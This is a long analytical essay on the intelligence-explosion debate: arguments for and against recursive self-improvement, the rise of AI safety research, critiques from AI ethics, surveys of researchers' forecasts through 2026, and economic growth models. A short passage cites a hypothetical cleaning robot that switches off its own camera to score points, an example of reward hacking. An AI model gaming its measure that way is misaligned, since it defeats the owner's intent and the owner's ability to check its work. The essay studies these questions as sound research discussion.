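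Most of the disagreement was about bottlenecks. Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, and repeated this in the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*. His examples included factories that build better factory robots and investors who reinvest their profits. He argued that none of these explodes because when one part of a system improves, another part holds it back, so progress is roughly linear. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy is full of bottlenecks and has still grown exponentially. This is a good reply to the claim of linear progress, but steady exponential growth is not an explosion either. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers are no faster than before, and guessed that progress might become fifty times as fast instead of a thousand. Chollet would presumably guess a much lower number, and neither had a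 measurement.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that scientific progress had recently been linear, but he blamed human institutions and thought a single machine would not share their faults. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that the people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. But he thought science was accelerating because each advance supplies tools for others, as when quantum physics helps to build computers and computers then simulate physics. He added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

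### From "singularity" to "AI safety"

Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers were taking up the concern under other names. Yudkowsky's organisation had dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so that it does what people want. The letter mentioned neither a singularity nor superintelligence. Thousands of people signed it, including LeCun, who could support it without accepting anything Kurzweil or Bostrom had written.

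Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Conitzer received one, with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, to study how AI could make ethical decisions, such as whether a self-driving car should do something likely to kill one person to avoid crashing into many. He chose a problem he knew how to begin, and admitted that AI researchers did not yet see how to address superintelligence. The grants brought respected researchers into the area, but much of the research would have been worth doing even if machines never surpassed people.

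*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published in June 2016, gave machine-learning researchers a list of experiments to try. Most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and used a cleaning robot as their example:

- It might knock over a vase because its goal mentions only dirt.
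- If it scores points for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera.
- Its owner can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- While trying out new ways to clean, it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and his colleagues acknowledged that others had discussed such problems in superintelligent machines. But they thought researchers could make progress without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. The robot that switches off its camera has the same fault as Russell's coffee robot, since each does what its score rewards instead of what its owner wanted. But a student could reproduce the camera robot's fault in a small simulation and publish the result, which was the kind of productive work Ng had said he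 could not find.

This change of subject made the concern respectable by separating it from the claim about an intelligence explosion. A researcher can solve all five problems without learning anything about whether machines will design better machines, so the rapid growth of AI safety research after 2016 is poor evidence that the field had come to expect a singularity.

In his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, returned to what the paper had left out. He contrasted two ways of thinking about the risks of machine learning. People who take the engineering approach study problems that current systems already have and expect some of them to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach, such as Bostrom, reason about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments that sound like science fiction. Steinhardt had started nearer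 the engineers, but came to think that most machine-learning researchers significantly underrate the philosophical approach. Large increases in scale had repeatedly given AI systems abilities that smaller versions lacked, so extrapolating current trends will miss some important changes. He still argued that thought experiments could not replace empirical work, and that findings from current systems often apply to later ones more widely than philosophers expect.

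### The objection from AI ethics

Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but thought Bostrom and his allies were discussing the wrong dangers. Ng made an early version of this complaint in 2017, when he said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of people losing their jobs (Stanford GSB, 2017). Lipton worried that people who feared conscious machines would overlook discrimination by algorithms and recommendation systems optimized only for clicks.

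Current Affairs set out the case at length in 2020. Its examples of present harm included search engines that showed degrading results about black women, facial recognition that governments could use against minorities such as the Uyghurs, and workers who labelled training data for a median of $2.75 an hour. By contrast, Russell gave only a handful of the 300 pages of *Human Compatible* to algorithms that reproduce human prejudice. Tegmark had suggested in a book that brain scans might make court verdicts faster and fairer. He raised the question of privacy, and the magazine added the question of whose brains the courts would scan.

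It also accused Bostrom's side of making a modern Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal had argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to live as a believer. If even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs every other problem, evidence about its likelihood no longer matters. This is a strong objection to anyone who argues that way, but it does not apply to Chalmers. He thought that a 1% chance would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about the problem, which is a small demand on a field with many thousands of researchers.

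Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres later developed the criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that pursuing a future utopia harms people now. They also argue that nobody can show that a system meant to do everything is safe because, unlike a bridge or a drug, it has no stated purpose to test it against. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks instead.

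The history explains where some of the money and enthusiasm came from, but an idea's origins do not show whether it is true. Kurzweil's hope of immortality, for example, does not refute Good's argument. The engineering argument is stronger, but it gives reasons not to build AGI rather than reasons to doubt that AGI is coming, so someone who fears an intelligence explosion could accept all of it.

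Russell replied that present and future harms can have the same cause. His example of a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal was social-media algorithms, which had learned to increase clicks by manipulating what people prefer. Current Affairs comes close to agreeing when it interprets Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a machine that destroys everything to make paper clips, as a description of companies that pursue only profit. But the critics' main complaint was that the two kinds of harm did not receive equal attention or money, which can be true even if they share a cause.

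The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of that complaint in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the claim that such talk distracts the public, but it is little evidence about whether it distracts grant-makers and legislators, who have fixed budgets and limited time.

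In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community produces and spreads its beliefs through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government. If a person first meets the argument on a forum, takes career advice from people who accept it and then enters a competition that assumes it, her agreement adds little independent evidence that it is true. The same caution applies to the researchers who laughed with Etzioni in Phoenix, since they too had learned from their colleagues which questions a serious scientist should ask.

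## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2011 to 2026

Surveys can give a broader view of the field than the laughter of Etzioni's audience in Phoenix or the individual opinions of Ng and LeCun, because they reach researchers who have not volunteered an opinion. Alexander Kruel, whose interviews supplied many of the dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database, began e-mailing researchers a list of questions in 2011. His questions included when machines would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and how likely such a machine was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years.

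In Kruel's interviews, Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level machines by 2028, and Nils Nilsson by 2050. Michael Littman, who works on machines that learn by trial and error, thought there was essentially no chance of a leap in intelligence within hours. In his view, intelligence comes from trying things in the world and seeing what works, and a machine can't speed that up by examining itself. Chollet and Yudkowsky took up this argument about bottlenecks a few years later. Kruel chose whom to write to and printed the replies he got, so his interviews can't be used to estimate how common any view was, but they record researchers' reasons, which later surveys mostly lack.

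### The first poll

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a survey they conducted in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. The survey asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower standard than doing every task. The median respondent estimated a 50% chance of such machines by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

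They also asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, others would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Ordinary, steady progress could produce that result in thirty years, so only the two-year answer bears much on an intelligence explosion, and most respondents thought so quick a transition improbable.

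The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from the conferences on general intelligence, whose participants typically gave earlier dates, and only 29 from the list of most-cited authors. Those 29 still gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050. But their median estimates for the next step were 5% within two years and 50% within thirty. Leaving out the enthusiasts therefore changes the odds of a fast transition much more than the date.

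### One poll and two headlines

Etzioni ran his own poll in 2016. He wrote to the 193 distinguished researchers whom AAAI had named as fellows, and 80 replied. According to Walsh, those who replied included Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni asked them when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it.

| Answer | Share of the 80 fellows |
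|---|---|
| Within the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

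Two months later Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied AI policy, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that they were worried. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. A late date also did not imply a lack of concern, since Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had also written that he thought the dates in his own poll were, if anything, too early. Adding the middle two rows instead gives 75% of the fellows expecting superintelligence to arrive.

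Both sums are correct. The widest answer covered any date 26 or more years away, so it grouped people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with people who expected it in 3000, and both sides could count them as support. The poll does show that hardly any fellows expected superintelligence soon, and that a quarter of those who replied to Etzioni thought it would never come. Russell had been surprised that year when the Stanford report seemed to take much the same view, calling superhuman machines impossible. The fellows' answers don't cover whether superintelligence would be dangerous or whether machines would reach it by improving one another.

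### Opinions on the explosion argument

The longest series of surveys began in the same year. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and several colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015, and 352 people answered, about a fifth of those invited. They put an argument to some of the respondents. If AI systems did nearly all research and development, the argument runs, their improvements would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents then said how likely they thought the argument was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their answers:

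| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half the respondents thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and nearly three in ten thought the opposite. The field was more divided than the public debate or the AAAI panel's 2009 report of "overall skepticism" might have suggested.

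The respondents were judging a milder claim than Good's, however. A tenfold acceleration of technology would transform the world, but it need not produce minds as far above ours as ours are above a mouse's. The word "could" weakens the argument further, because someone may accept that the feedback could have this effect without expecting it to. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise calls it a weakened form of the explosion argument, and infers that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. He also writes that over half of the respondents gave the argument more than a 40% chance, but the published shares add up to exactly half, just short of a majority.

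Grace and her colleagues also asked how soon technological progress would speed up if human-level machine intelligence already existed. The median respondent in 2016 saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. This fits the split over the explosion argument. Most respondents expected machines to speed up progress a great deal eventually, but doubted it would happen almost at once.

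They were even more cautious about superintelligence. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching the human level. *2022 AI Expert Survey Results* reports a median of 60% for the same outcome within thirty years. In *AI Impacts Survey*, his review of the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that such answers make no sense, because a machine built so differently from a brain would not surpass humans at everything by only a small margin. By the time it beat people at their best task, it would already be far ahead at the rest. He is probably right about most tasks. But the question requires a wide margin in *all* professions, including the one where machines caught up last, so an answer of 10% is not contradictory. That answer may still be too low for anyone who expects the last gap to close as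 quickly as the others did.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent rated the chance that the intelligence explosion argument is right as "about even" in both 2022, with 738 respondents, and 2023, with 2,778. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave human-level machines an even chance moved fourteen years closer. The "about even" band is twenty points wide, so it could hide a modest shift, and the 2016 median lay on its lower edge. Even so, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 apparently persuaded many researchers that capable machines were coming sooner, but not that such machines would set off an explosion. That is reasonable, since reaching milestones early is only weak evidence of an explosion.

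### A real problem, but not one for today

The 2016 survey also explains how researchers could dismiss the subject in public and take it seriously on a questionnaire. Grace and her colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument about machines with badly specified goals. Only 11% said this was not a real problem, and 70% thought it was at least moderately important. But 63% said working on it now was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

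Ng had said much the same with his remark about Mars. His public position was therefore closer to the majority view than the number of worried researchers would suggest, and most researchers were also more worried than their jokes implied. Researchers who think a danger is real but distant have no reason to bring it up at a conference, so their colleagues may conclude that nobody believes in it.

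Support for work on safety grew soon afterwards. In 2016 just under half of respondents wanted it to have a higher priority. The share was 68% in a separate survey from late 2019 and 72% in the newest AI Impacts survey. But *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports the 2019 survey, describes safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who wants medical software to fail less often could support that without thinking about superintelligence.

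### Dates that depend on the question

Journalists have focused most on the dates. In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The table lists the years by which respondents, taken together, gave each event a 50% chance.

| Survey | Answers used | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
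|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The answers in the last two columns were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 in 2024, though they ought to be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. Both questions ask what machines will be able to do, not whether employers will use them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, says that the researchers who ran it do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents asked about "every task" think of the tasks people set computers, but think of nurses, judges and priests when asked about "every occupation".

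Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, conceded that her headline date was biased because it left out the second question. The explosion questions are about what would happen once human-level machines exist. If many respondents picture a machine that still can't do a nurse's job half a century later, they are estimating the effects of something much weaker than the definition describes, which may partly explain their low odds of a rapid transition.

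Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, because the wording of the question stayed the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted wait for human-level machines fell from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed, so the predicted date moved only two years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved about twelve years earlier. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, so some of that shift may come from the new respondents. The next survey used the same six venues and still gave a date five years earlier.

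Smaller shifts in the forecasts may be noise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late-2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their collective date had moved from 2062 to 2076, while newly contacted researchers gave roughly the same date as the 2016 group. The fourteen-year shift was not statistically significant because the recontacted group was so small.

### The people who did not answer

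For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, 1,580 of them usable. The results will overstate the share of researchers who find an intelligence explosion plausible if those researchers were more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a 50% share of respondents would correspond to 33% of those invited. The results could equally understate the share if staff at the leading laboratories expect the fastest progress and have the least time for surveys.

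Grace (2025) answered complaints about the surveys' method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues included a check for participation bias in their peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey. Such checks can compare respondents with non-respondents on recorded facts such as citation counts, but not on opinions, because the non-respondents never gave theirs.

Critics have also questioned the sympathies of those running the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey to effective altruism, a movement that has come to treat AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. An organisation's sympathies can influence which questions it asks and which results it puts first, though they do not change people's answers. In the 2024 survey, the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent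 disempowerment was 10%. When a different team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher may put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes day to day.

Even a perfect sample would only reveal what researchers think. Researchers who publish at NeurIPS have shown that they can improve a learning system, but not that they can predict the combined effect of a thousand such improvements, and forecasters with better records than most have repeatedly underestimated AI. Researchers do know a good deal about how quickly easy discoveries are running out in their own specialties, which is relevant to an intelligence explosion, but none of these surveys included a direct question about it.

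### Scaling, breakthroughs and the answers of 2026

AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a presidential panel on the future of AI research, which surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. This finding concerns only one route to general AI, though some commentators took it as evidence against a singularity. Good's argument does not depend on the method, and Chalmers had expected that a new one would be needed. A researcher could even believe that current methods will fall short of general AI but will produce machines good at AI research, and that those machines will find what is missing.

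Another weakness of the AI Impacts series is the age of its data. Its newest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024, when respondents had not seen any of the models of 2025 or 2026. Not long before that survey, forecasts had shifted by twelve years in a single year. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading laboratories, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The data therefore probably underrepresent the people who see new systems first.

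The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters ("superforecasters") every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, in the panel's earlier answers, the median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". That is a very large effect, but well short of a break in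 human history.

A forecast of what a panel will agree on can differ from a forecast of what will happen, and the institute confused the two when it introduced the panel. It reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, then reworded the statement after a reader objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had in fact predicted that 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. An expert might give that answer because she thinks rapid progress has about a one in four chance, or because she is sure that progress will be middling but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

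In the most recent poll, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI about recursive self-improvement. Its definition required the process to continue with little human involvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% said this already existed, another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The poll also found that 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought the same of superintelligence.

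So at least some of these researchers believe that machines already improve machines, or soon will, and that this alone won't produce superintelligence. In Yudkowsky's terms, they think *k* is above zero but not yet above 1. But the 26.2% are only 27 people, and even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the true share could lie anywhere between about 18% and 35%. Newspapers again added up the same answers differently. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% of researchers asked for a slowdown in advanced AI. Alliancy added the 15.7% who wanted a temporary halt and wrote that more than half wanted to ease off. Sandle (2026) did the same in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

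## 2021 to 2026: the argument about growth rates

Chalmers regretted in 2012 that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. Ten years later David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, argued against it. Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. The two sides could start to argue about numbers, because economists had spent decades measuring how much research it takes to keep a technology improving.

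The economist William Nordhaus had already tested a related claim in 2021. In an *economic singularity*, computing and AI become so productive that economic growth accelerates without limit. Nordhaus reasoned that this depends on how easily information and computing can replace the other things an economy needs, such as labour. If the replacement is easy, information and computing should make up a growing share of the economy as they get cheaper, and productivity should grow faster and faster. He looked for several such signs in economic statistics and concluded that a singularity was not near. Few singularity forecasts can be tested like this before the predicted event. But these tests would detect a singularity late, because AI could speed up research inside a few laboratories for years before national statistics changed.

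### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The singularity hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow a great deal. Thorstad points out that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slow for an intelligence explosion. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

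Growth like this can stop without warning. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where catches take longer and longer because the remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The closest example to AI is computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's law takes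 more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the people working on it.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power, and nobody can quickly make all of these thousands of times more efficient. Physics also limits hardware, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

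His last argument is that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Like Hutter's chess example, however, this argument depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially.

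Thorstad then examines the arguments for fast growth. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person samples the growth curve at only one point, at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain requires. To produce an explosion, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. He inferred this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort stayed roughly constant, but Bloom's figures show that the effort on chips rose 18-fold.

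These objections succeed against both philosophers, since neither had shown that returns to research effort would not fall. But the lack of a good argument for fast growth is not evidence that growth will be slow. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 draft and, more cautiously, "undersupported" in the published version. Falling returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion if research effort grew faster than the returns fell.

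### The reply and a simple model

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which requires the kind of growth Thorstad doubts, from a weak version, which requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with safety.

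That seems right about safety. If AI improved a thousandfold in three years and then stopped, people would have had little time to check what they had built, whether or not the growth was hyperbolic. But the weak version leaves out much of what Good and Chalmers claimed. Someone could accept it and still agree with Thorstad that there is little reason to expect machines as far above people as people are above mice.

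Davidson and his co-author also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth accelerates. The essentials fit into one equation, of a type that economists have used since the 1990s to study innovation:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*ᴸ × *S*⁻ᴮ

- *S* is the level of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard, so *S* doubles when the power needed halves.
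- *E* is research effort.
- *L* is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress. If *L* is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If *L* is 0.5, twice the effort raises it by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- *B* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *B* is 0.5, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases.
- *c* is a constant.

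While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does it, better software also means more or better researchers. Suppose that *E* is then proportional to *S*. Replacing *E* with *S*, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into *c*, gives a growth rate of *c* × *S*ᴸ⁻ᴮ. Each doubling of *S* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2ᴸ⁻ᴮ. Successive doublings take less time if *L* exceeds *B*, more time if *B* exceeds *L*, and the same time if the two are equal, in which case growth is exponential.

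Thorstad's fishing-pond analogy implies that *B* is above zero, but *B* must also exceed *L* to prevent an explosion in this model. Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance amounts to setting *B* at zero. If *L* is 1, each doubling then takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion.

Much smaller differences between *L* and *B* also matter. If *L* − *B* is 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, because 1/2^0.2 is about 0.87. If *L* − *B* is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

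| Months needed | *L* − *B* = 0.2 | *L* − *B* = 0 | *L* − *B* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Third doubling | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| First three together | 31.5 | 36 | 41.6 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| Infinitely many | 93 | never | never |

In the first column, each time is about 0.87 times the one before, so the times add up to 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months with the unrounded ratio. In the model, the software therefore becomes infinitely good in less than eight years. In the last column there is no explosion, and after 93 months the software is only about 46 times as good as at the start.

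For the first few years, however, the two cases look similar. After 24 months, *S* has grown 4.5-fold in the accelerating case and 3.7-fold in the slowing one, a gap of about 22%. Researchers can't measure software progress nearly that precisely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect published estimates of how much the computing power needed for a given result falls each year. One study estimates a threefold improvement and a later one tenfold, though the tenfold figure covers the whole process of building a model and the threefold one only its first stage of training.

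Real laboratories also change several things at once, so progress could speed up even if AI contributed nothing. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. When METR reported in 2026 that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, people disagreed about the cause. Robin Hanson lists several possible explanations in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, including a one-off jump, saturated benchmarks and a shift of computing power to a different kind of training. If an early doubling takes ten months instead of twelve, most of these would explain it about as well as an intelligence explosion would.

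### Whether better software means more researchers

The model assumes that research effort keeps pace with software. One critic of Davidson's paper doubted this because a thousand identical copies of an AI would share the same blind spots, whereas each person a company hires brings different training and ideas. A defender replied by imagining a company that could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would suffer from groupthink.

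Systems that already run many AI agents in parallel provide a little evidence on this. The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder problems. The gains diminish very quickly and may stop altogether, far below what models of an explosion assume. Naam concedes that the experiments are few and that better ways of dividing up the work could change the result. AI research also includes many routine tasks that agents can share, so results on hard puzzles probably understate the value of extra agents.

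The equation can allow for this. Suppose effort grows only as *S* to the power *a*. If *a* is 0.5, software twice as good provides only 41% more effort. Growth then accelerates if *a* × *L* exceeds *B*, which is a stricter condition than *L* exceeding *B* when *a* is below 1. Thorstad's example of 33 million-fold growth in transistors is more relevant here than to the scale of intelligence, because it suggests that large technical gains might add little to research ability.

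### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the ratio *L*/*B*, which they call *r*, instead of *L* and *B* separately. If effort has grown just fast enough to keep the technology's growth rate steady, then *r* is the number of times the technology doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. When *a* is 1, an explosion requires *r* above 1.

Moore's law shows why falling research productivity does not settle the question. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, so *r* was about 5. Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find therefore passes this test easily. There was no explosion in chip density because better chips did not do the research, so research effort grew only as fast as the industry could pay people.

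An essay in the magazine Asterisk disputes Bloom's explanation that productivity fell because ideas are getting harder to find. Whether an explosion happens depends more on the size of the fall than on its cause. Extra researchers might achieve less because easy ideas have run out, which raises *B*, or because they get in one another's way, which lowers *L*, and either change reduces *r*.

The estimates for AI itself are lower than those for chips and closer to the threshold. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Those values would be enough for acceleration if effort kept pace with software, but the speed varies widely across the range. If *L* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, infinity is about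 nine years away at an *r* of 1.2 and about three and a half years away at 1.9. The paper also warns that the result rests on limited data and simplified assumptions.

Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of about 1, the threshold, by assuming that both efficiency and research effort triple every year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, *r* is about 2.1. Another study in their collection finds that the methods behind early training improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would make *r* about 0.4 or 0.8. The published evidence is therefore compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown, even leaving aside how much research AI can do.

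All these estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Applying them to machines requires assuming that adding machine effort meets the same difficulties as adding human effort.

### When researchers have to wait for computers

The discussion so far has treated research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs computers to run experiments as well as people or machines to think of them. By one estimate in the review by Cunningham and colleagues, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI provides a million times as many researchers but the number of chips stays the same, most of those researchers might be left waiting for computing time.

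How much they would achieve depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between thinking and computing, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If σ is high, researchers who can't run an experiment can reason out the answer or design an experiment that needs less computing. If σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without more computers. The table shows how much research output would grow with a fixed stock of computers, if both inputs carry equal weight in the standard equation.

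| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | about 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling however many researchers are added, so an explosion driven by software alone dies out. There is no ceiling when σ is above 1. As with *L* and *B*, the cases are hard to tell apart early on and differ enormously only later. In this table, ten times the researchers never raises output much more than fourfold, and doesn't raise it at all when σ is zero.

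*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories. It infers σ from how the laboratories' spending responds to changes in the relative prices of computing and labour. If computing gets cheaper and laboratories buy so much more that its share of their spending rises, it is replacing labour, and σ is above 1. If its share falls, the two are complements, and σ is below 1.

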